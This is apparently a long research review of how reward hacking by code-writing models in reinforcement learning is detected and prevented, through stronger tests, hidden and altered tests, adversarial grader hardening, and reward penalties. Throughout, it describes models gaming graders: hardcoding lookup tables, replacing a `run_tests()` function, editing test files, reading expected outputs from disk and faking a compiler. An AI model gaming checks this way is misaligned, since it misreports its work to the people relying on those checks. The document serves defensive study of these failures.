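On 7,538 older problems, AutoCode's verdicts matched the official ones for 91.1% of about 196,000 human submissions, compared with 81.0% for HardTests, the next best method. AutoCode accepted 3.7% of wrong programs, compared with 12.1% for HardTests, but rejected 14.1% of correct ones. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, its verdicts matched the official ones for 98.7% of programs written by language models. Zhou and colleagues could not run the other methods on this second set, so only the first set compares AutoCode with HardTests.

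The generators catch many of the same wrong programs. On the recent problems, the full system accepted 1.3% of wrong programs, and removing any one generator raised this only to between 1.4% and 1.7%.

Error rates from different papers are hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues found that CodeContests+ rejects 31.6% of correct programs, while Shi and colleagues reported about 4% after filtering out invalid tests and repairing the checkers.

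### Mutation testing

Testers need a wrong program before they can aim tests at it. Mutation testing creates wrong programs, called mutants, by planting small faults in a correct one, for instance by changing < to ≤, shifting an index by one or deleting a check. The tester runs candidate tests on all the mutants and keeps the tests that expose them. The share of mutants that a suite catches is its mutation score.

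For example, one mutant of the correct largest-sum program starts `best` at 0. Only the fourth test, [−3, −1, −2], exposes it, so the tester keeps that test. Another mutant never starts a new run and keeps adding numbers to the old one. The visible test [−2, 5, −1] already catches this error, since the mutant returns 3 instead of 5. Some mutants give the same answers as the original on every input, so even a perfect suite may score below 100%.

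AutoCode uses mutants for interactive problems, in which the contestant's program exchanges messages with a judging program. A language model writes three candidate judging programs and several mutants of the reference solution. The system prefers a candidate that accepts the reference solution and rejects the most mutants.

Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, an idea DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978. If they do, most real bugs are small, and planted faults are a fair substitute for them. A second assumption, called the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch small faults will also catch most large ones.

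The assumption only partly holds for a policy trained to pass tests. Many of its honest attempts are close to correct, like the buggy largest-sum program. A lookup table is nothing like the correct program, but almost any input missing from the table exposes it. Programs that use the wrong method and still get most inputs right are harder to catch. An example is a program that always takes the best-looking next step when the task requires planning ahead. A small edit to a correct program is unlikely to produce a program of this kind.

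Training also weakens the assumption over time. A policy in training drifts towards whatever faults the suite still misses, whereas human programmers do not usually adapt their mistakes to the suite. Mutants are an easy way to start a suite, but later tests need to target wrong programs that the policy writes.

### Training a test writer alongside the policy

Several recent systems train a model to write tests alongside a model that writes code, so the test writer trains on the code writer's new mistakes as they appear. Joint training risks collusion, because a model rewarded both for writing tests and for passing them can do well by making the tests easy. It also risks invalid tests, because a test writer rewarded only for making programs fail could give wrong expected answers.

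Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CURE, in which one model does both jobs. For each task, the model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests, and CURE runs every program on every test. It labels a program correct if it passes all the trusted tests that came with the task. The reward for each new test then follows two rules:

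- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

CURE scores the programs only on the trusted tests, so the model cannot raise its own programs' scores by writing easy tests. The 7B and 14B models trained this way improved in coding accuracy by 5.3% on average.

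The labels are the weak point. The table applies CURE's rules to the earlier group of eight programs: three correct ones, a lookup table, two copies of the buggy program and two that crash. In the last column, the trusted tests are only the three visible ones, which accept the lookup table and both copies of the buggy program.

| New test | Reward with accurate labels | Reward with labels from the three visible tests |
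|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] should give 6 | +2 | +2 |
| [−3, −1, −2] should give −1 | +5 | 0 |
| [−3, −1, −2] should give 0 (invalid) | −3 | 0 |

With weak labels, the test that exposes the false positives receives no more reward than an invalid test and less than a test that catches only crashes. CURE needs no reference solutions, which makes training data easier to collect, but the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that CURE still depends on trusted tests.

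*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, which uses a reference solution and two separate models, a test writer and a policy that writes programs. UTRL discards any test that the reference solution fails. The test writer earns one reward for the share of the policy's programs that its valid tests catch, and another for the share of its tests that are valid. A suite of one trivial test could earn the full second reward, so if a suite has fewer tests than a set minimum, UTRL divides the number of valid tests by that minimum. With a minimum of ten, a single trivial test earns 0.1 instead of 1. The policy's reward is the share of valid tests its programs pass. After training, the policy wrote code about as well as a model trained on the original tests.

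Neither CURE nor UTRL shows the test writer the program it has to break. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that the program has to be hidden to prevent collusion when a single model writes both the code and the tests. Their system uses two models with opposing rewards, so the test writer can safely read the policy's code. The reference solution corrects any wrong expected answers, and half of the test writer's reward is for validity. The test writer produced trivial tests when its whole reward was for validity, and training became unstable when none of it was.

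Code-A1 also measures how much it helps to let the test writer read the policy's programs. With a 1.5B model, the average score on three coding benchmarks was 56.95% when the test writer could read them, 55.00% when it could not, and 56.23% when training used human-written tests. The advantage of training with this access over training on human-written tests was no more than about one point at any model size. The trained test writers improved more at giving correct expected answers than at finding faults. For the 7B model, accuracy in sets of five tests rose from 28.7% to 37.2%, while the mutation score rose only from 51.3% to 53.1%.

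Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, addressed the problem that a small model almost never writes a test that is both valid and able to break a given program, so at first it would earn almost no reward. Their system, TCS, begins by rewarding any valid test that does not copy an example from the task. It later requires the test to break a wrong program that the policy wrote recently. A trained 7B model scored 24.1% on TACO problems in a single attempt, and 35.4% when it wrote 16 programs and used its own tests to choose one. Before training, choosing among 16 programs this way raised its score only from 14.4% to 18.7%.

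| System | Models | Source of trusted answers | Do the new tests affect the policy's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | One | Tests supplied with the task | No |
| UTRL | Two | Reference solution | Yes |
| Code-A1 | Two | Reference solution | Yes |
| TCS | One | Reference solution and supplied tests | No |

The single-model systems avoid collusion by keeping the new tests out of the policy's reward, so the new tests don't stop the policy from gaming the old ones during training. The two-model systems do strengthen the reward, but they depend on a correct reference solution.

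Two further designs change where the wrong programs come from or how they are labelled. *ATGen* (2025) uses a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new buggy programs for the test writer to break. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) records the share of trusted tests that each program passes, instead of labelling it right or wrong. In all of these systems, the test writer could learn to expose only the bugs it met in training. *LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends freezing the trained test writer and evaluating it on new tasks, with wrong programs from other model families.

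### Attacking the whole grader

A grader can have faults that adding test inputs will not fix, for example in how it reads answers, measures time or protects its files. Developers can look for these faults by attacking the grader before a policy does.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests graders by adapting fuzzing, a security technique that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to find faults. Ray gives wrong answers to a grader and to a stricter version of it. An answer that only the original grader accepts points to a fault in that grader. A deliberately flawed code grader accepted 55% of wrong programs. This fell to 26% when programs had to return the right answer rather than just print it, and to zero with hidden tests.

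This was a small demonstration on tasks such as reversing a string, with faults that Ray planted. The main set of code samples contained no correct programs and a follow-up had only four, so the results provide little evidence about how often the stricter grader would reject correct code.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested real graders by telling three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models could not see the graders' code, but at least one succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A later paper by an overlapping group counts the same 3,632 successful attacks as covering 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both figures measure how many tasks a determined attacker can cheat on, which may be far more than a policy would learn to cheat on by itself.

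Zhong and colleagues then repaired graders with a loop of three agents.

1. The hacker tries to earn the full reward without doing the task. It can read the grader's code, which makes up for some of its limitations.
2. The fixer changes the grader to block the attack.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

When tasks share grading software, the fixers also share their repairs across tasks. In KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics chips, one task's final grader contained fixes from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself.

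The KernelBench results show why the solver matters. With Gemini 3 Flash as hacker and fixer, the loop cut the attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 61% to 0%. But the repaired grader also rejected every honest solution. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution, which did not call a standard function that many real solutions need. After an extra repair, the grader accepted 92% to 98% of honest attempts, and the attacks still failed.

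A real solver took part in the test on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%, and its success rate in honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%. The success rate of attacks based on previously published exploits fell less, from 50% to 39%.

### Hardening against stronger attackers

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the loop by moving the grader into a separate sandbox that receives only the files it needs to judge, and by adding more checks on each repair. A reviewer rejects changes that alter the task, known honest solutions must still pass, and a new solver must succeed without hints. These checks are necessary because model-written repairs are often wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found that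 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block exploits failed on the gold patch.

GPT-5.6-Luna, a fairly weak model, did the hardening, and stronger models then attacked the results. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate sandbox only | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
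| Attack using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolating the grader produced more than two-thirds of the improvement against attacks without hints. It did almost nothing against an attacker that could read the grader's code, since that attacker can tailor its output to the checks. The repair loop helped more against this attacker, but with diminishing returns. The attacker's success rate fell to 76.8% after two rounds of repair, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen.

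The repairs therefore hold up fairly well against a stronger attacker that cannot see the grader, but poorly against one that can. A policy in training normally cannot see the grader, but it receives a reward after every attempt, which gradually reveals what the grader accepts. In Ray's experiments with flawed graders for maths answers and tool commands, a simple search that saw only the rewards found an exploit within two tries in at least 94 of 100 trials. The search chose from a pool of ready-made answers, which made finding an exploit easier than in a real task, but training also allows far more than two tries.

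The remaining weaknesses are concentrated in a few tasks. Claude Opus 5's 12.1% success rate without hints comes from 37 successful attacks, all on the same 18 tasks, where it succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts. A policy that kept returning to those tasks could earn false rewards reliably, so removing them from the training set may be safer than relying on the low average. Zeng and colleagues leave integrating the loop into training and measuring its effect on the policy to future work.

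Further repair will not fix every task. Zhong and colleagues describe one that asks an agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. From inside the task's sandbox, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so a grader that inspects only the final state cannot distinguish the two.

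## Hidden, freshly generated and altered tests

A lookup table can return stored answers only for inputs it contains, so to pass a test this way, the policy must obtain the test's input and expected output.

Developers can keep the policy from knowing the test inputs in advance by hiding the tests while it writes its program, generating new inputs when grading begins, or altering tests it may have seen. The table below applies each defence to the largest-sum task. The altered test reverses the original list, which does not change the largest sum, so developers can reuse the original answer.

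| Test | Correct program | Lookup table | Plausible but wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible: [2, −1, 3] should give 4 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hidden: [−3, −1, −2] should give −1 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Freshly generated: [4, −6, 5, 1] should give 6 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Altered: [3, −1, 2] should give 4 | Passes | Fails | Passes |

All three defences expose the lookup table, but the choice of inputs still matters for honest-looking wrong code.

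### Restricting access to the tests

Models that learn to cheat in one setting may hardcode visible tests in another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an environment in which models learned to override the grader. When the trained models were then tested on HumanEval, 5–40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits, usually through hardcoding. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of such behaviour rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards.

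Hardcoding earns very little reward on hidden tests. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 700 programs written for LiveCodeBench by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty contained a hack, and 56 of these hardcoded sample inputs and outputs. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the exception also contained a correct general solution. The model evidently kept hardcoding even though it did not help on the benchmark. Hardcoding may have earned partial credit during training, because the reward was the share of tests passed.

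In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested how access to the tests affects cheating. They altered tests to contradict the task description, by changing one expected answer or by adding a second copy of a test with a different answer. A program that follows the task description fails these tests, so they counted every pass as cheating. The tasks included 349 from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from reported problems in real software projects. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with an added conflicting test.

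Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. The design almost guarantees this, since a program is unlikely to produce an arbitrary wrong answer that the model has never seen. The more informative result is that the models also solved fewer of the original tasks when the tests were hidden.

A likely reason is that tests often contain requirements missing from the description, which a model has to guess if the tests are hidden. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites a review by OpenAI in which annotators flagged 38.3% of sampled SWE-bench tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

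Read-only access was a compromise that restored the models' legitimate scores and stopped them from editing the tests, which was the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated. Models could still write programs that detected a test and returned the required answer, or that redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. OpenAI's models used these methods more often, so read-only access reduced their cheating less.

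Allowing several submissions, with a report on failed tests after each one, also raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the honest pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Giving GPT-5 the option to stop and flag a faulty task lowered its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### How much the reward gives away

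A hidden suite usually stays the same throughout training, and the policy receives a reward after every attempt, so it could gradually learn what the tests contain.

Machine learning competitions face a similar problem, because entrants who submit repeatedly to a leaderboard can end up fitting their entries to the hidden data used for scoring. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, mention reporting scores less precisely and limiting resubmissions as common precautions. A pass-or-fail reward is already as imprecise as a score can be, but training lets the model resubmit many times.

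Each pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this limit to estimate how much a model can learn from reinforcement learning. In one experiment with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each, the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits.

Even if each attempt revealed a full bit of information about the hidden tests, 32 attempts would provide far too little to reconstruct a test suite. Specifying one list of three integers between −100 and 100 takes about 23 bits, so 32 bits would be enough for the input of only one such test. Ten tests would take about 230 bits for the inputs alone.

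Real attempts reveal much less. A guess with a one-in-1,000 chance of passing yields about 0.011 bits on average, because it nearly always fails, as expected. A small experiment on bledden's personal blog is consistent with this. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, bledden trained models to memorise a random number from 1 to N and found that the number of attempts needed to learn from right-or-wrong rewards was roughly proportional to N.

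All-or-nothing rewards make it even harder for a policy to reconstruct the hidden tests. A lookup table with the correct outputs for nine of ten hidden tests gets a reward of 0, the same as an empty table. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, each correct row raises it, so the policy can build the table one row at a time.

However, the policy can game the tests without reconstructing them if it comes across a wrong program that passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the set of wrong answers a grader accepts can stay fixed while the policy learns to produce them more often.

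Suppose a task has a yes-or-no answer, and the answer to every hidden test is "no". In one attempt out of 100, the policy writes a program that just prints "no". If it makes eight attempts each time it meets the task, there is a 98% chance that it will write such a program at least once in 50 visits. When it does, and the other seven attempts fail, training strongly reinforces a program that passes without using the input.

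*Agnostics* (2025) reports a similar case with a more generous reward. A program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer received a reward of 0.2, and the policy began to write programs that ignored the task and printed a constant such as "0".

There is little direct evidence about how far a policy can exploit a fixed hidden suite over a long training run. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) offers some reassurance, because it found that training on maths problems still worked well when 60% of the stored answers were wrong. A random wrong answer rarely earned a reward, presumably because the policy rarely produced it. When 90% of the answers were wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labelled problem.

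*RLoop* (2025) found that in standard training the reward drifts away from performance on separate validation problems. This would happen if the policy were learning the grader's weaknesses, but also if it were just overfitting to the training problems.

The closest direct test is Zhang's comparison of a fixed, leaky suite with a stronger one, using five training runs of 400 steps for each. The results bound the average effect of the choice of suite on new tasks. They do not establish how much the policy learned about the leaky suite, because it could learn which wrong programs pass on its training tasks without doing noticeably worse on new ones.

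### Fresh inputs at grading time

If the grader generates new inputs for each round of grading, the policy has no fixed list of inputs to learn. The grader then needs an input generator and a way to compute the right answers immediately, usually by running the reference solution.

Fresh inputs help less with rare bugs. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, a fixed suite that misses the bug always misses it, while 100 fresh tests catch it in about one round of grading in ten. Over many rounds, a correct program therefore earns slightly more reward than the buggy one. Grading errors also become more random, which makes them less harmful.

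Freshly generated tests catch a bug only if the generator can produce an input that exposes it. It also makes sense to give every rollout in a group the same fresh inputs. Otherwise, two copies of one program could receive different rewards by luck, and the update would reinforce one and discourage the other.

### The graders in Multi-step SWE

Multi-step SWE, a benchmark of 69 software tasks, combines all three defences. Each task has 5 to 15 steps in which an agent builds on its own earlier code. After each step, a grader in a separate container rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and tests it. Most of the graded cases are hidden, but many steps include public checks so the agent can confirm that it has understood the instructions.

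In the 18 optimisation tasks, the agent has to make parts of a real software library faster without changing their output. A step earns 1 only if the output is correct and the speedup exceeds the reference solution's. An agent could cheat by saving the answers during the correctness check and returning them during the speed test. The grader prevents this by generating inputs at grading time and using different ones for the two checks. It also changes the input on every timed call, because a program that cached its answers fooled an early version of the grader.

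In the 20 version-upgrade tasks, the agent builds software that follows a published standard, then updates it as the standard changes. Many standards have official conformance tests that anyone can read, so an agent could hardcode the expected outputs. The graders therefore add altered versions of these tests. For Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs, they change account balances and gas limits, which cap how much computation a transaction can use. These changes make the stored answers wrong, so a program has to implement the rules to pass.

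Hiding a test from the agent is not enough if the agent's program can find it during grading. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders and found that a program submitted for a task about the Go programming language could read the expected outputs from disk, and it passed 62 of 133 cases. Submitted programs no longer have permission to open those files.

Programs that always return the same answer need a separate defence. In a web page layout task, "display: block" is correct for most elements, so a program could score well by always returning it. The grader therefore gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct.

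These attacks show that the weaknesses were real, but they came from people trying to break the graders, so they are weak evidence of how often a policy would find the same weaknesses in training. Multi-step SWE evaluates finished models, so it does not show how training against its graders would affect a policy's behaviour.

### Isomorphic perturbation testing

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on altered tests that uses logic puzzles. The models read descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and had to give a general rule that picks out the eastbound ones. In the paper's simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

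A model can also just state that train0 goes east, much like a lookup table entry. This answer labels both trains correctly, so a grader that checks only the labels accepts it.

Isomorphic perturbation testing checks the same answer twice:

1. The grader applies the answer to the original puzzle.
2. It renames the trains and cars, for instance changing train0 to t1 and car0 to c1, but leaves their colours and other properties alone.
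3. It applies the answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the statement about train0 no longer refers to anything.

The two puzzles are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different names, so a genuine rule has to work on both. An answer that passes the check on the first puzzle but fails on the second counts as a shortcut.

Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini took 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, although the paper's detailed counts for high effort add up to 83. Some shortcuts were plain lists of eastbound trains. GPT-5 also produced a list disguised as a rule that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars.

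The share of puzzles that GPT-5-mini solved with a genuine rule also rose, from about 55% at low effort to about 80% at high effort, a gain of roughly 250 puzzles. Most of the shortcuts came on the hardest puzzles, which suggests that the model listed trains when it could not find a rule.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the models they classed as not trained with RLVR. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three Olmo models known to have had RLVR took no shortcuts either.

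The training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. For the copy trained with the original check, the scores on the two checks began to separate around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. For the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

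The model learned to take shortcuts when the grader accepted them, and a simple renaming removed the incentive. But there was only one run of each kind, and the renamed check both set the reward and measured the result. That check would not detect a shortcut that identified each train by a full description of its cars, because renaming doesn't change those descriptions. Testing the rule on new trains would be a stronger check.

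The tasks are also logic puzzles, not ordinary code. Most programs take values such as numbers and strings as input, and changing these usually changes the right answer. A developer has to find a change whose effect on the answer is known, such as reversing the list in the largest-sum task, or rerun a reference solution.

### SpecBench and its gap

Hidden tests can differ from the visible ones in kind as well as in their inputs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks in which agents write whole systems, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows in separate queries, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

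Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. With every model, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden pass rates varied widely. The gap also grew with the size of the reference solution. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 to 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in solution size, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

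In the most blatant case, the agent was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. This compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The same run had earlier produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Training on visible tests would favour the lookup table for the same reason.

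The gap does not necessarily come entirely from gaming, because a genuine attempt with integration bugs, which appear only when features interact, also produces one. Zhao and colleagues argue that a genuine solution should pass both suites because the specification already requires the combinations, but this assumes the solution has no such bugs.

Honest bugs can cause a large gap between visible and hidden test scores. Suppose a program handles every feature correctly on its own and each pair of features correctly with probability 0.9. A test that combines five features involves ten pairs, so if the errors are independent, the program passes about 35% of such tests (0.9^10), 65 points below its score on single-feature tests. One SpecBench database had the same scores, 100% on visible tests and 35% on hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found that its features worked separately but did not share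 information properly, and they say this was not deliberate.

Other results also point to honest mistakes as a large part of the gap:

- Manual inspection found few deliberate exploits and many programs whose features failed to work together.
- Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they simply wrote more bugs.
- Making tests of combined features visible had mixed effects. The gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, and several others barely moved.

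A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed all of a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. Its developers never used SpecBench, where it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The gap therefore mostly reflects a missing feature that the standard suite never checked, and has little to do with combining features.

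Multi-step SWE contains a similar honest failure. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. Two public tests and 22 hidden tests covered this feature.

SpecBench's gap is therefore a better measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often agents cheat, which it measures poorly. The overstatement may also be more useful to measure for training, because a reward based on the visible tests would reinforce the faulty database as well as the fake compiler.

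### Why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie

EvilGenie seems to find the opposite, since its held-out tests added little to what a language model judge could detect. This is mainly because Gabor and colleagues used a different kind of hidden test for a different purpose. They took 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. These tests came from the same suite as the visible ones, so they tended to miss the same faults.

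Claude Code exploited those blind spots without seeing the held-out tests. On some problems it wrote a program that worked for small inputs and guessed the answer for large ones, for instance by always printing 0. Three programs that guessed like this passed all the visible and held-out tests.

Held-out tests also raised false alarms. Across the three agents in the main comparison, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks and three relied on guesswork, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a corner case. A failed test shows only that a program is wrong, whereas the judge could read the code and tell a stored answer from a mistake.

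Claude Code sometimes hardcoded a few answers and still failed the visible tests. The judge could catch these attempts, but a rule that flags programs for passing the visible tests and failing the held-out ones would miss them.

This matters when counting attempts to cheat, but much less for a pass-or-fail reward, because these programs would not earn it anyway. On problems with sound tests, no program with hardcoded answers passed every held-out test, so even these few extra tests would have been enough to withhold the reward from all of them.

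Bad tests were a stronger trigger for cheating. On nine problems, the grader rejected some valid answers or had tests that contradicted the description. One problem called for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but its grader accepted only (20250126, 1) for the input 1. Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems and on one of the other 145. Hiding the tests on such problems would stop the hardcoding, but correct programs would still fail.

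The judge may also have succeeded partly because the programs it read were short. As the judge, GPT-5 missed no hacks on the problems with sound tests and raised one false alarm, though the full set of programs used to compare judges contained only 12 hacks. Zhong and colleagues found in ImpossibleBench that judges caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 changed a program to match a faulty test and explained the change as "backward compatibility", which the judge accepted.

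## Penalising hardcoding in the reward

When the policy has access to some of the tests, the reward it gets for hardcoding their answers determines whether training encourages hardcoding.

### From test results to a number

A reward can be all-or-nothing, or it can give partial credit equal to the fraction of tests passed. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead squares that fraction, which makes the last few tests worth far more than the first few, and stops counting passed tests at the first failure.

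Suppose a task has 20 tests, which the grader runs in order, and the policy has access to the first three. The table shows the reward each rule gives if the grader stops counting at the first failure.

| Program | Tests passed before the first failure | All-or-nothing | Fraction | Squared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, fails the 19th test | 18 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
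| Honest, fails the 13th test | 12 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Lookup table for the three visible tests | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

The reward also depends on the order of the tests. If the grader ran a hidden test first, the lookup table would get no reward under any of these rules, but neither would a program without hardcoded answers that failed that test.

The lookup table's score of 0.15 is the main argument against partial credit. DeepCoder, an open coding model released in 2025, received a reward in training only when its code passed every test, because partial rewards can teach a model to print the answers to the public tests.

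Squaring cuts the lookup table's reward from 0.15 to 0.0225, but because GRPO scores each program relative to its group, this helps only when the group contains a program that scores higher. If the other seven programs in a group of eight all fail the first test, the lookup table's advantage is +2.65 under both rules, the same as a full pass would get in its place. If one of the seven is the honest program that fails the 13th test, the lookup table's advantage is +0.28 with the plain fraction and −0.21 with the squared one.

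Partial credit therefore rewards hardcoding most strongly on tasks where nothing else works, but those are also the tasks where partial credit is most useful. If the policy solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct program, so the policy usually learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. Fu and colleagues give this as their reason for rewarding partial success.

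To compare the three rules, they trained Qwen3-4B-2507 with each one on the same data. The scores are the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on two LiveCodeBench sets.

| Reward | Version 5 (167 problems) | Version 6 (175 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Fraction | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared fraction | 70.40% | 61.57% |

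The gain from rewarding partial success is fairly convincing. The further gain from squaring is three or four problems on each set, and repeating the training might change the results by that much. Fu and colleagues attribute this further gain to less "shallow test-case hacking", but they report only benchmark scores, not how often each model hardcoded answers.

### What a penalty costs

Another approach is to look for gaming directly and take the reward away when it appears. A detector can inspect three kinds of evidence:

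- **The source code.** A language model can look for test inputs or expected answers copied into the program. *Countdown-Code* used GPT-5-nano in this way to measure hardcoding, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).
- **A second set of tests.** Failing hidden tests after passing the visible ones can point to stored answers, though in EvilGenie this also flagged honest attempts.
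- **The record of the run.** The commands, edits and network requests can reveal that the policy changed a test file or downloaded the published fix.

Every detector makes mistakes, and these determine how large the penalty should be. Suppose passing pays 1, failing pays 0, and a flagged program loses P. If the detector catches a fraction d of the gaming programs, gaming pays on average

1 − dP

Suppose a program receives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, and a penalty P is subtracted if a detector flags it for hardcoding. If the detector catches a fraction d of hardcoded programs, hardcoding has a lower expected reward than failing only when P is greater than 1/d. An imperfect detector therefore needs a penalty larger than the whole reward. For example, P must exceed 1.11 if the detector catches 90% of cases. But a correct program that is wrongly flagged then receives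 less than 0, so training discourages it more than a program that fails.

A smaller penalty does less harm when a program is wrongly flagged as hardcoded, but gaming still earns more reward than an honest attempt when the policy cannot solve the task. Screening avoids this trade-off by dropping flagged rollouts from the update, so they are neither rewarded nor penalised, but it leaves the policy with fewer rollouts to learn from.

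### Penalties, screening and prompting compared

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* benchmarks these options on Qwen3-4B. Its coding environment uses medium and hard LeetCode problems and has one deliberate loophole. The grader calls a function named `run_tests()`, and a policy can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. This is tampering with the grader rather than hardcoding, but the penalties work the same way.

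Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. When the loophole was left open during training, the model discovered it after about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems. In another 14%, it replaced the tests even though its answer was correct.

The benchmark combines penalties and screening with three main detectors. The first labels every rollout correctly as cheating or not. The second is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The third is a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each combination had three training runs.

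| Detector | Cheating with a penalty | Cheating with screening | Problem-solving ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | About 0% | 0.9% | Better than training with no loophole |
| Probe | 0% | One of three runs learned to cheat | Clearly better than with the judge |
| Judge | No run above 20% | Two of three runs learned to cheat | Clearly worse than with the other detectors |

Penalties protected against cheating better than screening did. Across all the detectors, including deliberately weakened versions of the perfect detector, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. Screening harmed learning somewhat less, scoring 2.3 percentage points higher at the same detector accuracy.

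Even perfect screening let some cheating develop. The screen removed wrong answers that replaced the tests but kept correct ones that did the same, so training still reinforced the habit of replacing the tests. The model sometimes replaced them when its answer was wrong.

The one penalty run that failed illustrates the arithmetic above. A passing program received a reward of 3.5, including 0.5 for correct formatting, while a program caught cheating received only the 0.5. With 90% detection, the average reward for cheating was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. A penalty of 4 instead of 3 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged programs more harshly.

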